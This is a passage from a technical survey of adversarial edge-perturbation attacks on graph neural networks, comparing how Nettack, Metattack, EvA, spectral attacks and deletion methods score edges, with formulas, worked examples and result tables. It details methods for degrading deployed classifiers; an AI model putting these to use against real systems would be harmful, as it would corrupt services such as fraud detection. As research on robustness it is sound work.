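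On Cora and Polblogs, the nodes misclassified after GraD mostly had a confidence of 0.4 to 0.7 in the wrong class, while those misclassified after MetaDist clustered near 1. Peng and Xu see this higher confidence as an advantage because confident errors are harder to reverse.

Two of their other arguments are weaker. The first is that reverse KL's larger gradients make it easier to select the best edge. Multiplying a loss by ten multiplies every edge's gradient by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged, so any benefit must come from how the loss divides weight among nodes. The second is that reverse KL leads to confident errors because it is "mode-seeking", but that term describes what happens when a model minimises the divergence, and MetaDist maximises it. A more direct explanation is that reverse KL is largest when the student puts all its probability on the class to which the teacher assigns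 the lowest probability.

### Testing reverse KL against other losses

The table gives the mean accuracy (%) over ten training runs of a GCN trained on the altered graph, with an attack budget of 5% of the edges. This version of Metattack also uses predicted labels for the unlabelled nodes.

| | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.8 | 72.1 | 95.2 | 85.6 |
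| Metattack (cross-entropy) | 75.2 | 68.3 | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| GraD (negative probability) | 69.5 | 60.5 | 74.4 | 79.9 |
| MetaDist with KL | 75.0 | 67.4 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| MetaDist with a fixed teacher | 68.4 | 61.5 | 72.4 | 76.3 |
| MetaDist | 67.2 | 57.6 | 68.1 | 73.8 |

Replacing reverse KL with KL reduced the damage MetaDist caused by 5 to 10 points, to a level close to Metattack's. Since nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the direction of the divergence matters.

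The evidence that reverse KL beats negative probability is weaker, because Peng and Xu did not run MetaDist with negative probability as the loss. The nearest comparison is between GraD and MetaDist with a fixed teacher. MetaDist did more damage on three graphs, by 1 to 4 points, and less on Citeseer, by 1 point. But the two methods differ in more than the loss, since GraD assigns each unlabelled node to a single class, while MetaDist uses the teacher's full set of probabilities. Much of MetaDist's lead over GraD on Citeseer and Polblogs comes from updating the teacher, which lowered accuracy by about 4 points on each.

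The attack was weaker against a GAT, reducing its accuracy on Cora from 84.4% to 78.6%. This was less than half the drop on the GCN, but still the largest of any attack in the comparison.

### Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein distance remain untested

No published attack on a GNN appears to rank edges by Jensen-Shannon or Wasserstein distance, and no direct comparison shows how much damage either would do. Two recent studies of edge deletion don't include either distance among their baselines. *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval* compares its method with degree, PageRank, random choice and a gradient-based attack. *Graph Poisoning for Node Rank Manipulation*, by Hosseini, Hamidi Rad and colleagues, uses seven baselines, none of which is a divergence between distributions.

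Researchers do use these measures for other purposes. *Semantic Interpretation and Validation of Graph Attention-based Explanations for GNN Models* (2023) uses the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how a model's attention weights shift when its input graph changes, in order to explain the model's predictions. *Graph-based methods coupled with specific distributional distances for adversarial attack detection* (Nwaigwe, Carboni and colleagues, 2023) uses Wasserstein distance to recognise manipulated images. The method turns the most relevant connections inside an image classifier into a graph and compares the graph's properties with those from the training images.

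*Multi-Task Learning on Networks* (Ponti, 2021) comes closest to defining an edge score. For each edge of a water network, it computes the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of node-to-node distances with and without that edge. An attacker who sees only the edges could rank deletions the same way. However, a deletion that lengthens many routes does not necessarily affect a GNN's predictions.

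Defenders use KL in a similar way. *Are All Edges Necessary?* (2022) scores each existing edge by adding the KL divergences in both directions between the predictions for its two nodes. A defender can then look for edges with unusually large divergences. The paper also adds the divergence between the nodes' features, so that the score depends less on the surrogate's accuracy. An attacker could use the same formula to look for unconnected pairs with a large divergence, but even if the formula is good at detecting harmful edges, it may not pick the most harmful ones to add.

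Distribution measures can also help an attacker stay unnoticed. *Disttack* (2024), an attack on GNNs trained across several machines, ranks edges by gradient but adds a loss term for the difference between the graph's homophily distributions before and after the attack. Because the measure acts as a constraint here, the attack's results provide little evidence of how well the same measure would select harmful edges.

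These distances would be fairly easy to test directly in existing attacks. In NMA, an evaluator could replace the entropy distance with Jensen-Shannon or Wasserstein distance and keep the surrogate, degree factor, shortlist size and budget the same. Jensen-Shannon may do poorly in NMA because, like cosine distance, it levels off for nodes that the model confidently assigns to other classes. It looks more promising as a loss in MetaDist. In the two-class example above, its gradient would be 0.06 when the student's probability for the correct class is 0.90, 0.27 at 0.50 and 0.05 at 0.01. Like reverse KL, it would therefore concentrate on uncertain nodes.

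## Scoring edges with surrogate models, gradients and embeddings

Degree, similarity and divergence predict harm indirectly, from properties of the two nodes an edge would join. An attacker with a trained model can estimate the harm directly from how much a change would lower the target's margin, raise a loss or move the nodes' embeddings (the vectors a model uses to represent them). These estimates usually take more computation, and their accuracy varies widely.

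### Recomputing the margin

Nettack, which is a grey-box attack, tries each permitted change on its linear surrogate while the weights $W$ stay fixed. For a target $v$ of class $y$, the score of a change $e$ is

$$s(e) = \max_{c \neq y}\,[\hat{A}_e^2 XW]_{vc} - [\hat{A}_e^2 XW]_{vy}$$

where $\hat{A}_e$ is the averaging matrix after the change. This is the target's margin with its sign reversed, so the highest score goes to the change that leaves the lowest margin. An attacker who doesn't know the target's true class uses the predicted one. Nettack proceeds greedily: in each round it scores every edge and feature change that passes its filters, then makes the best one.

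Multiplying out $\hat{A}_e^2$ for every candidate would be far too slow. Zügner and colleagues avoid this by writing each entry as a short sum. With $\tilde{d}_i = d_i + 1$, the weight of another node $u$ in the target's final average is

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{vu} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_v \tilde{d}_u}}\left(\frac{A_{vu}}{\tilde{d}_v} + \frac{A_{vu}}{\tilde{d}_u} + \sum_k \frac{A_{vk}A_{ku}}{\tilde{d}_k}\right)$$

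The first two terms apply only if $v$ and $u$ are neighbours, and the sum runs over the neighbours they share. Flipping one edge changes two degrees and at most a few of these terms, so the attacker can update each entry in constant time. In the eight-node graph, nodes 4 and 5 share only node 1, which gives node 5 a weight of $(1/5)/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.06. If the attacker adds the edge 4-6, node 6 becomes a second shared neighbour, and the weight rises to $(1/5 + 1/4)/\sqrt{15}$, or 0.12.

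For a direct attack, Nettack's time per round grows with the number of nodes times the size of the target's two-step neighbourhood. Feature changes are easier to score than edge changes. The surrogate's output is linear in the features, so a gradient gives the exact effect of changing them. The output is not linear in the edges, so Nettack recomputes the margin for edge changes.

### The margins in the eight-node graph

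Suppose the surrogate gives each first-class word a weight of +1 and each second-class word a weight of −1. Each node's starting value is the average weight of its words, so nodes 1 to 4 start at 1, nodes 5 to 7 at −1 and node 8 at 0. Positive values indicate the first class, so node 4's value after two rounds of averaging is its margin. After one round, node 4 has $1/2 + 1/\sqrt{10} = 0.816$, and its only neighbour, node 1, has 0.833. After the second round, node 4 has $0.5 \times 0.816 + 0.316 \times 0.833 = 0.671$.

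The table repeats this calculation for each of the six candidates.

| Added edge | New neighbour's degree | Its starting value | Its weight at node 4 | Its value after one round | Node 4's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | – | – | 0.671 |
| 4-2 or 4-3 | 2 | 1 | 0.29 | 1.05 | 0.788 |
| 4-8 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.422 |
| 4-5 | 4 | −1 | 0.24 | −0.22 | 0.271 |
| 4-6 or 4-7 | 2 | −1 | 0.29 | −0.47 | 0.164 |

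Nettack would choose node 6 or node 7. Ranking by lowest degree would put node 8 first, and ranking by lowest feature similarity would leave nodes 5, 6 and 7 tied.

Node 8 gets the largest weight of any new neighbour but has no second-class evidence of its own. An edge to it lowers the margin only by diluting node 4's own features, whose weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3 in each round. Node 5 starts with only second-class words and gets not much less weight than node 6. They differ more in what they pass on in the second round, because node 5's edge to node 1 brings in first-class evidence that partly cancels its own, while both of node 6's original neighbours belong to the second class. The best candidate therefore has a modest degree, and its features and neighbours clearly belong to the other class. Recomputing the margin also corrects the noise score, which wrongly ranks node 8 above node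 5.

One edge isn't enough to flip node 4's predicted class. After adding edge 4-6, Nettack would rescore the remaining changes and add edge 4-7, which brings the margin to −0.078.

These margins are exact for the surrogate but only estimates for the victim, which has a ReLU and may be retrained on the altered graph. They transfer well to a GCN and less well to models that differ more from the surrogate. Zügner and colleagues also attacked Column Networks, a GNN that combines neighbours differently. After retraining, the Column Network still classified 17% of the targets correctly on Cora-ML and 47% on Polblogs, compared with 1% and 6% for the GCN.

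### Ranking edges by gradient

Testing candidates one by one is practical for a single target but slow for a global attack. A gradient estimates the effect of every pair in one calculation. The attacker treats the entries of the adjacency matrix as continuous numbers, differentiates a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that rises as predictions get worse, and scores each pair by

$$g_{ij} = (1 - 2A_{ij})\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ji}}\right)$$

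The first factor is 1 for an addition and −1 for a deletion, since deleting an edge lowers its entry.

The fast gradient attack (FGA) uses the target's own loss. In each round, it runs a trained GCN forwards and backwards once, which is fast, then flips the node pair with the highest score. *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) classes FGA as a white-box method, but a grey-box attacker can run it on a surrogate, as Fang and colleagues did.

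Metattack, a grey-box poisoning attack, has a harder derivative to compute because the victim will train on the altered graph. Its loss depends on the edges in two ways:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dA} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{d\theta}{dA}$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights at the end of training. The first term is the effect of the edges on the averaging, with the weights held fixed. An evasion attack needs only this term. The second term is the effect of the edges on the weights. To calculate it, the attacker trains a surrogate for a fixed number of steps and differentiates through all of them, and the result is called a meta-gradient. Metattack then makes the change with the highest score and trains the surrogate again, so a 5% budget on Cora requires 253 training runs.

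In the eight-node graph, the gradient ranks the additions correctly but misestimates how much each one changes node 4's margin. The table compares the predicted and actual changes.

| Change | Predicted by the gradient | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Add 4-6 or 4-7 | −1.04 | −0.51 |
| Add 4-5 | −0.77 | −0.40 |
| Add 4-8 | −0.62 | −0.25 |
| Add 4-2 or 4-3 | +0.11 | +0.12 |
| Delete 4-1 | +0.01 | +0.33 |

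The first small increase in a new edge's weight has more effect than the rest, so the gradient overestimates the harm of the useful additions by roughly a factor of two. It also suggests that deleting edge 4-1 would hardly matter, although doing so raises the margin by half.

### Where gradients mislead

A gradient describes the effect of an infinitely small change, so it can mispredict the effect of adding or removing a whole edge. Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradient for several entries of the matrix against the actual change in loss and found that the gradient sometimes had the wrong sign. They also compared Nettack with FGSM, a gradient attack from image research that they adapted to graphs. The table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN still classified correctly after each attack. The random attack connects the target to nodes of other classes.

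| | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| Random | 61 | 60 | 36 |
| FGSM | 3 | 7 | 41 |
| Nettack | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The gradient attack was nearly as good as Nettack on the two citation graphs, but it did slightly less damage than random choice on Polblogs. Recomputing the margin is not always better than using gradients, however. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, FGA, whose surrogate was a GCN like the victim, flipped more Citeseer targets than Nettack. An approximate score from a model like the victim can therefore compete with an exact score from a simplified model.

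The effect of changing an edge also depends on which other edges have changed, which a separate gradient for each edge cannot capture. Deleting 4-1 from the original graph raises node 4's margin from 0.671 to 1, because it leaves the node with only its own first-class words. If the attacker has already added 4-6, the same deletion lowers the margin from 0.164 to −0.071 and flips the prediction, because node 6 becomes node 4's only neighbour and its weight rises. An attacker who ranks all changes once, on the clean graph, would never make this deletion, but one who recomputes the scores after every change would find it in the second round.

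In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) looked for both problems on Cora-ML. They sampled possible new neighbours for a node and compared the gradient with the loss after one and two flips. For each node, they found several edges where the gradient had the wrong sign, and several pairs where making both flips moved the loss in the opposite direction from either flip alone. The problems are therefore easy to find, but the experiment doesn't measure what share of all edges they affect.

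The third difficulty is choosing the loss. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the attacker needs a smooth substitute. Cross-entropy is one option, but the tanh of the margin, which PR-BCD uses, wastes less of the attack budget.

### Searching without gradients

EvA, the attack that Akhondzadeh and colleagues propose, is a genetic algorithm. It evaluates whole sets of edge changes by running the model, so it measures the actual effect of discrete flips and of their interactions. It can also use accuracy directly. With a budget of $\delta$ changes, it works as follows:

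1. Draw 1,024 random sets of $\delta$ changes, each change with at least one end at a node under attack.
2. Apply each set to the graph and record the model's accuracy.
3. Pick parents by repeatedly drawing two sets and keeping the more harmful one.
4. Splice together parts of two parents to make each new set, then replace about 1% of its changes at random. The replacements go to nodes that the model still classifies correctly.
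5. Repeat for 500 rounds.

On average across the experiments, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11 points more than the best earlier attack. The table gives a GCN's accuracy (%) on Cora-ML after an evasion attack. Its accuracy before the attack was 81.1%. The budget is a share of the edges that touch the attacked nodes. LR-BCD is a version of PR-BCD that may not raise any node's degree by more than half, and "EvA, local" follows the same rule.

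| | 2% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGA | 76.9 | 64.6 | 57.5 |
| LR-BCD | 75.9 | 64.4 | 57.4 |
| PR-BCD | 73.2 | 58.5 | 47.2 |
| EvA, local | 69.8 | 56.1 | 52.9 |
| EvA | 69.0 | 42.0 | 35.4 |

At a 5% budget, EvA reduced accuracy to 53.0%, and PR-BCD reduced it to 66.5%. The test set has about 280 nodes, so the budget is roughly 80 edges. EvA therefore turned about one correct prediction into an error per changed edge, and PR-BCD about one for every two changed edges.

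An ablation separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the search. It measures accuracy (%) on the same graph when EvA either minimises accuracy or maximises cross-entropy, and when random replacements can go either anywhere or only to nodes the model still classifies correctly.

| Objective | Replacements | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | anywhere | 78.9 | 76.9 |
| Cross-entropy | nodes still correct | 72.5 | 68.8 |
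| Accuracy | anywhere | 54.0 | 48.3 |
| Accuracy | nodes still correct | 53.0 | 42.0 |

With cross-entropy, EvA did less damage than PR-BCD, so abandoning gradients doesn't help if the attacker keeps a poor objective. But most of EvA's lead over PR-BCD must come from its search, because EvA was only slightly weaker with PR-BCD's loss, the tanh of the margin, than with accuracy. More computation also helped EvA, whereas PR-BCD barely improved with more steps or with blocks of up to four million node pairs.

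Tests on single targets fit this explanation. EvA uses the tanh loss for these tests because accuracy on one node is either 0 or 1 and doesn't measure partial progress. PR-BCD flipped more targets than EvA with one edge change, but fewer with two or more. With up to ten changes, PR-BCD failed on 16 Cora-ML nodes and EvA on two. Gradients are less effective when an attack depends on the combined effect of several edges. With a budget of one change, an attacker needs neither method and could try all 2,809 possible changes at the target.

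EvA and PR-BCD both use most of their budgets on low-degree nodes, but EvA uses more than PR-BCD on nodes with higher degrees and larger margins. EvA still relies heavily on low-degree nodes. The local rule, which prevents a node with one neighbour from gaining a second, reduced EvA's damage by 14 points at a 10% budget.

The 11-point average depends on the setting. It comes from experiments in which the victim trained on only part of the graph. When the victim trained on the whole clean graph, the three attacks that Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared on Cora-ML were within about two points of one another at budgets of 15% and 20%. On Amazon-Computers, a dense graph of products that customers buy together, EvA led PR-BCD by four points at a 1% budget but by only about one point at 5%, which is within the margin of error. On OGB-ARXIV at a 1% budget, the plain version of EvA did slightly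 less damage than PR-BCD. EvA did more damage when it split the targets into groups and attacked one group at a time, but splitting the targets also improved PR-BCD.

EvA also needs many model evaluations, about half a million for a run of 500 rounds with 1,024 sets. In principle, an attacker with query access could run it by using the model's original predictions in place of the true labels, but few real systems would answer that many queries. EvA is more useful as evidence that some combinations of edges do much more harm than those chosen using gradient rankings.

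### Estimating the shift in embeddings

Some models, such as DeepWalk, have no class scores to attack. DeepWalk learns an embedding for each node from random walks over the edges, and people may later use the embeddings for classification or to predict missing edges. In *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) score edges by how much changing them would degrade the embeddings as a whole.

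Training DeepWalk is equivalent to compressing a large matrix, which records how often nodes occur close together on the walks, into $K$ dimensions. The information lost in the compression is

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(\sum_{p > K} \sigma_p^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

where $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its separate patterns. The attacker wants the discarded patterns to be as strong as possible. Recomputing them for every candidate would take too long, so the attack estimates them from the eigenvalues of the graph. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ and its eigenvector $u$ satisfy $Au = \lambda Du$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. If the eigenvectors are scaled so that $u^{\top}Du = 1$, flipping the edge between $i$ and $j$ shifts $\lambda$ by approximately

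$$\Delta\lambda \approx \Delta w\left(2u_iu_j - \lambda(u_i^2 + u_j^2)\right)$$

with $\Delta w = 1$ for an addition and −1 for a deletion. The attack proceeds in four steps:

1. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the clean graph once.
2. List the existing edges, except for one per node so that no node becomes isolated, and draw 20,000 unconnected pairs at random.
3. For each candidate, estimate the new eigenvalues and from them a bound on the new loss.
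4. Flip the candidates with the highest estimated loss.

The first step takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of edges. Scoring the candidates takes a few seconds on the graphs tested. The attacker needs only the edges and DeepWalk's settings.

In the eight-node graph, the second-largest eigenvalue is 0.82, and its eigenvector is positive on nodes 1 to 4 and negative on nodes 5 to 8. An eigenvalue this close to 1 means that a random walker tends to stay in one half of the graph. According to the formula, adding an edge from node 4 to node 6 or 7 would lower this eigenvalue by 0.23, an edge to node 8 by 0.18 and an edge to node 5 by 0.15, while an edge to node 2 or 3 would raise it by 0.02. The full score combines the shifts in many eigenvalues, but here this one is enough to find Nettack's choice without features or labels, because the two halves of the graph match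 the two classes.

### Why centrality doesn't identify these edges

Bojchevski and Günnemann checked whether a simpler rule, based on node degree or edge centrality, could have found the 1,000 edges that their attack ranked highest on Cora-ML. They grouped edges by the degrees of their two ends and calculated what share of each group the attack had selected. Low, medium and high degrees were all represented. They also compared the edge centrality of the selected edges with that of the remaining ones and found no clear difference between the two distributions.

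So neither degree nor edge centrality could separate the selected edges from the others. The comparison covers DeepWalk and apparently only deletions, since it compares the selected edges with the graph's other edges. It doesn't contradict the evidence that added edges harm a GCN more when their endpoints have low degree.

The design also describes only which edges one attack selected, not how much harm each edge does. Comparing the attack with simple deletion rules tests harm more directly. Removing the 500 edges that the attack ranked highest, about 6% of the total, lowered DeepWalk's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 5.2%. Removing the 500 with the highest eigenvector centrality lowered it by 0.7%. For a GCN trained on the same graphs, the drops were 2.3% and 0.6%. With 250 edges, however, the centrality rule lowered the GCN's score more than the attack did, by 6.3% compared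 with 3.3%. Since the centrality rule did ten times as much damage with half as many edges, the GCN figures are probably too noisy to show which method does more damage.

An embedding model's loss can be a misleading proxy for classifier accuracy. Deleting edges between high-degree nodes was the best simple rule for raising DeepWalk's loss, but not for lowering the accuracy of a classifier trained on the embeddings.

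The same study gives further evidence that gradients are a poor way to score candidates. For 20,000 random candidates, the loss approximation behind its gradient-based attack had a correlation of only 0.11 with the true loss, compared with 0.90 for the eigenvalue estimate.

For a single target, the change in the overall loss is a poor way to rank edge flips. Bojchevski and Günnemann estimate how each flip at the target would change its embedding, feed the new embedding to a classifier and rank the flips by margin. The method requires labels and resembles Nettack, but it uses an approximate embedding instead of the exact surrogate output. With a budget of the target's degree plus three, it changed the predicted class of 78% of target nodes on Cora-ML, compared with 34% for random flips.

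### Spectral attacks without a known victim

GF-Attack, by Chang and colleagues, applies the same eigenvalue formula to attacks on GNNs. Xu, Sun and colleagues, in *Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening*, go further and assume that the attacker doesn't know what kind of model the victim is. Their attack, STACK, relies on the fact that GCNs and random-walk methods both pass information through a scaled adjacency matrix. The scaling differs, but the eigenvalues don't. STACK scores a flip by how far it moves them:

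$$\left|\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda'_i)^{2k}} - \sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^{2k}}\right|$$

Here $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda'_i$ are the eigenvalues before and after the flip, with an edge from every node to itself, and $k$ is the number of steps that information travels. Like the DeepWalk attack, STACK scores a random sample of candidates, but it also updates the eigenvalues and eigenvectors after each flip, so it accounts for earlier flips when choosing later ones. When the accumulated error grows too large, it recomputes them exactly.

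The table gives the drop in a GCN's macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes), in percent. Telecom is a network of phone calls, and the model's task is to detect fraudsters in it.

| | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Highest degree | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepWalk attack | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| GF-Attack | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
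| STACK, clean-graph scores only | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| STACK | 5.3 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| White-box attack | 11.4 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 |

Neither of the older spectral attacks did more damage than random flips on any of the four graphs. The comparison puts both at a disadvantage, because one was designed to attack DeepWalk and the other to attack individual targets. But the DeepWalk attack also did less damage than random flips to node2vec, a closely related method, lowering its score on Cora-ML by 3.3%, compared with 6.4% for random flips. That conflicts with the results of Bojchevski and Günnemann, and the cause isn't clear from the published figures.

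STACK with clean-graph scores uses the same kind of eigenvalue estimate as the two older attacks but does at least twice as much damage as either in most cases, probably because it maximises the overall movement of the eigenvalues. Updating the scores after each flip to account for interactions, without the exact recomputation, raised the drop from 4.0% to 5.0% on Cora-ML and from 3.1% to 4.3% on Polblogs. These are good results for a structure-only attacker, although the white-box attack still did about twice as much damage on Cora-ML.

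GOttack (2025) shortens the list of candidates by considering only nodes with particular orbits, which are the roles a node can play in small subgraphs. For example, in a path of three nodes, the two ends share one orbit and the middle node has another. An attacker can find these orbits from the edges alone, but they carry no information about class. In the eight-node graph, the two halves mirror each other, so nodes 2 and 6 have the same orbits. Yet connecting node 4 to node 2 raises node 4's margin to 0.788, while connecting it to node 6 lowers the margin to 0.164. An attacker who shortens the list by orbit therefore still needs another score to choose among the remaining candidates.

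### Connecting injected nodes

When the attacker adds new nodes, the candidates are the existing nodes to which they could connect. PEA, the attack in *PEANUT*, ranks these with a single query. The attacker reads the victim's output matrix $Z$, which has one row per node, and computes $u_1$, the eigenvector of $ZZ^{\top}$ with the largest eigenvalue. The connections between existing and new nodes are then

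$$A_v = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\Delta\, u_1 \mathbf{v}^{\top}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ divides the weight equally among the new nodes and $\Delta$ sets the budget. ReLU removes negative connections, and the attacker first chooses the sign of $u_1$ that leaves the most positive ones. By default the new nodes have no features. Kohli and Sikdar prove that, without ReLU and for a linear GCN, a formula of this form changes the outputs as much as possible, provided that the attacker uses $XW$ in place of $Z$. With $Z$, it is a heuristic.

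If the model has only two classes and its output is a single margin, $u_1$ is proportional to the margins. PEA then connects most strongly to the nodes the model is most confident about. PGA instead targets fragile nodes, because it counts errors, while PEA measures how far the outputs move.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a linear GCN loses when the attacker adds 1%, 5% or 10% more nodes. The first row gives the best result in each column from four earlier injection attacks.

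| | Cora, 1% | Cora, 5% | Cora, 10% | PubMed, 1% | PubMed, 5% | PubMed, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier attack | 2.2 | 28.3 | 37.9 | 13.3 | 20.1 | 29.5 |
| Random weights | 0.9 | 33.3 | 56.4 | 7.9 | 29.4 | 38.5 |
| Degree | 0.4 | 10.6 | 55.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 43.0 |
| Eigenvector centrality | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| PEA | 0.7 | 41.6 | 58.7 | 6.3 | 35.5 | 42.1 |

PEA does a lot of damage at the larger budgets, but random weights do almost as much, and they do more at 1%. Much of PEA's effect therefore comes from the kind of connection it allows, not from the choice of nodes. The budget limits the sum of the squared weights, so an attacker can spread it over a very large number of weak connections. At 5% on Cora, the budget allows 625 ordinary edges. If the attacker instead spreads it evenly over all possible connections between 135 new nodes and 2,708 existing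 ones, their total weight is about 15,000, in a graph with 5,278 edges. Kohli and Sikdar also describe a version with ordinary edges, in which each new node connects to the existing nodes with the largest entries in $u_1$. The budget of that version is more comparable to the edge budgets of other attacks.

An attacker who can write directly into the scaled matrix $\hat{A}$, after the software has adjusted for degree, can lower accuracy on Cora by 59 points with only two new nodes. Accuracy falls to 27.7% and macro-F1 to 6.2%, the same as if the model assigned every node to a single class that makes up 27.7% of the test set. The damage is the same at every budget tested. The attack depends on the software accepting an unchecked matrix, so a program that computes $\hat{A}$ itself from ordinary edges would not have this weakness.

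## Choosing edges to delete, with a test on node retrieval

Some attackers can remove edges but not create them. On many social networks, for example, a user can end a friendship alone but needs the other person's consent to start one. Li and colleagues point out the reverse case, in which users of a recommender system can buy new items but cannot delete their purchase histories.

An attacker who may delete only a target's own edges often has just three or four to choose from, and few of these deletions do much harm. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) tried every possible one-edge change at each target of a two-layer GCN. Adding one edge could flip 79.6% of the targets on Cora and 84.7% on Citeseer, while deleting one could flip only 14.3% and 13.8%. Allowing either kind of change gave the same figures as additions alone, so an addition could also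 flip every target that a deletion could. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, the strongest attacks mostly added edges on every model tested, including the defended ones.

Deletions become more useful when the attacker can make several. In the eight-node graph, deleting any one of node 1's edges leaves its prediction correct, but deleting the right three flips it.

### Which neighbour to disconnect

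Li and colleagues also argue that deleting edges can do only limited damage, because a GCN can still classify a target node from its own features after all of the node's edges are gone. This holds when an attacker deletes every edge, but deleting only some of them can do more damage.

Nodes 1 and 5 in the eight-node graph show why. Each has four neighbours, and the degrees of those neighbours are the same. The table gives each node's margin for its correct class after one deletion, computed with the linear surrogate from the previous section.

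| Deleted edge leads to | Neighbour's degree | Node 1's margin | Node 5's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| no deletion | – | 0.799 | 0.514 |
| node 4 (from 1) or node 8 (from 5) | 1 | 0.592 | 0.522 |
| node 2 or 3 (from 1), node 6 or 7 (from 5) | 2 | 0.656 | 0.320 |
| the other hub | 4 | 1.149 | 0.883 |

For node 1, the best edge to delete is the one to node 4, the neighbour with the lowest degree and so the largest weight. Choosing the lowest-degree neighbour fails for node 5, because that neighbour, node 8, holds one word from each class, and deleting the edge to it slightly helps node 5's classification. The edge between the two hubs is the worst choice for both, because it is their only direct source of evidence for the wrong class.

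Deleting all four of node 1's edges raises the node's margin to 1. Deleting only the edges to nodes 2, 3 and 4 leaves node 5 as its only neighbour, so the margin falls to −0.035 and the prediction flips.

An attacker who deletes edges should therefore reverse the similarity rule for additions and cut off the neighbours that most resemble the target. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2025) supports this with estimates for three homophilous and three heterophilous graphs. On average, deleting an edge within a class was worse for a GCN's validation loss than deleting one between classes.

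*SEA* (Wang, 2025) turns the idea into a white-box attack. The attack builds a second graph that links each node to the 20 nodes with the most similar hidden vectors in the victim model. Comparing this graph with the original gives each node $p$ a position $V_p$ in a space that stretches the directions in which the model is most fragile. The attack scores each edge by the squared distance between its two nodes, $\lVert V_p - V_q \rVert^2$, and deletes the edges with the lowest scores.

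On Citeseer, deleting 5% of the edges this way lowered a GCN's accuracy from 70.0% to 66.9%, compared with 67.9% for random deletion. Deleting 30% lowered it to 65.5%, compared with 67.1%. The attack lowered accuracy more than random deletion did at all six budgets, but only by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Part of this gap may be noise, since random deletion lowered accuracy less at a 20% budget than at 15%. Raising the attack's budget from 5% to 30% lowered accuracy by only another 1.4 points, which suggests that most of these edges have little effect on the model's accuracy.

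### What a deletion changes inside the model

In a GCN, deleting an edge removes the neighbour's contribution to a node's average and lowers the node's degree, which raises the weights of the remaining terms. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) separates these effects by comparing structural deletion, which recomputes all the weights, with message suppression, which sets the neighbour's contribution to zero but keeps the old weights.

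Suppressing an edge's messages and deleting the edge can lead an attacker to different conclusions. Suppressing the messages along edge 5-8 lowers node 5's margin from 0.514 to 0.414, which suggests that deleting the edge would help the attacker. But deleting it raises the margin to 0.522, because the remaining neighbours in the second class gain weight.

Di Mauro and colleagues proved that deleting an edge and suppressing its messages are equivalent in models that sum the contributions of a node's neighbours with fixed weights, such as GIN. They then ranked edges for graph classification using two versions of one attribution method, one for each operation, and tested both rankings under both operations. For GCNs and a later version of the GAT, the comparison between the rankings depended on the test operation in 10 of 11 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 10, each ranking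 changed the model's output more under the operation it was built for. The standard implementation of GNNExplainer, a popular method for finding the edges behind a prediction, uses message suppression. An attacker who uses its scores to choose which edges to delete is therefore ranking them for a different operation.

In a poisoning attack, deleting an edge also changes the weights the model learns. Heo and colleagues estimate this effect and the direct effect on message passing separately, then add them. On Cora, the two effects were similar in size but only weakly correlated, so a score that covers just one of them misses much of the harm. The combined estimate had a correlation of up to 0.95 with the measured effect of a single edge change. However, they measured that effect by fine-tuning the model with a special objective that matches the estimate, and the estimate might agree less closely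 with the results of ordinary retraining.

### Redundancy and walk centrality

The most detailed evidence on redundancy comes from research on privacy. D'Angelo, Gullo and colleagues (2026), in *Lethe*, test methods for edge unlearning, which aims to make a trained model forget particular edges without retraining it. To find edges that are easy or hard to forget, they define a score called WalkCentrality. For a GCN with $k$ layers, it is

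$$C_{\text{walk}}(i,j) = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} w_t(i)\; w_{k-1-t}(j)$$

where $w_t(i)$ is the sum of row $i$ of $\hat{A}^t$. The first factor is the total weight of the walks that reach $i$ in $t$ steps, and the second is the total weight of those that leave $j$ in the steps that remain. The formula leaves out the weight of the edge itself. The score is therefore high when both ends already carry a lot of signal from elsewhere, which should make the edge's own contribution less important.

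The results on three graphs fit this reasoning. Photos and Computers link products that customers buy together, and DBLP is a citation graph. The second column is the rank correlation between an edge's score and the rise in training loss after its removal. The last two columns show the median distance that the hidden vectors of an edge's two ends moved, for the 5% of edges with the lowest scores and the 5% with the highest.

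| | Correlation with loss increase | Movement, lowest scores | Movement, highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
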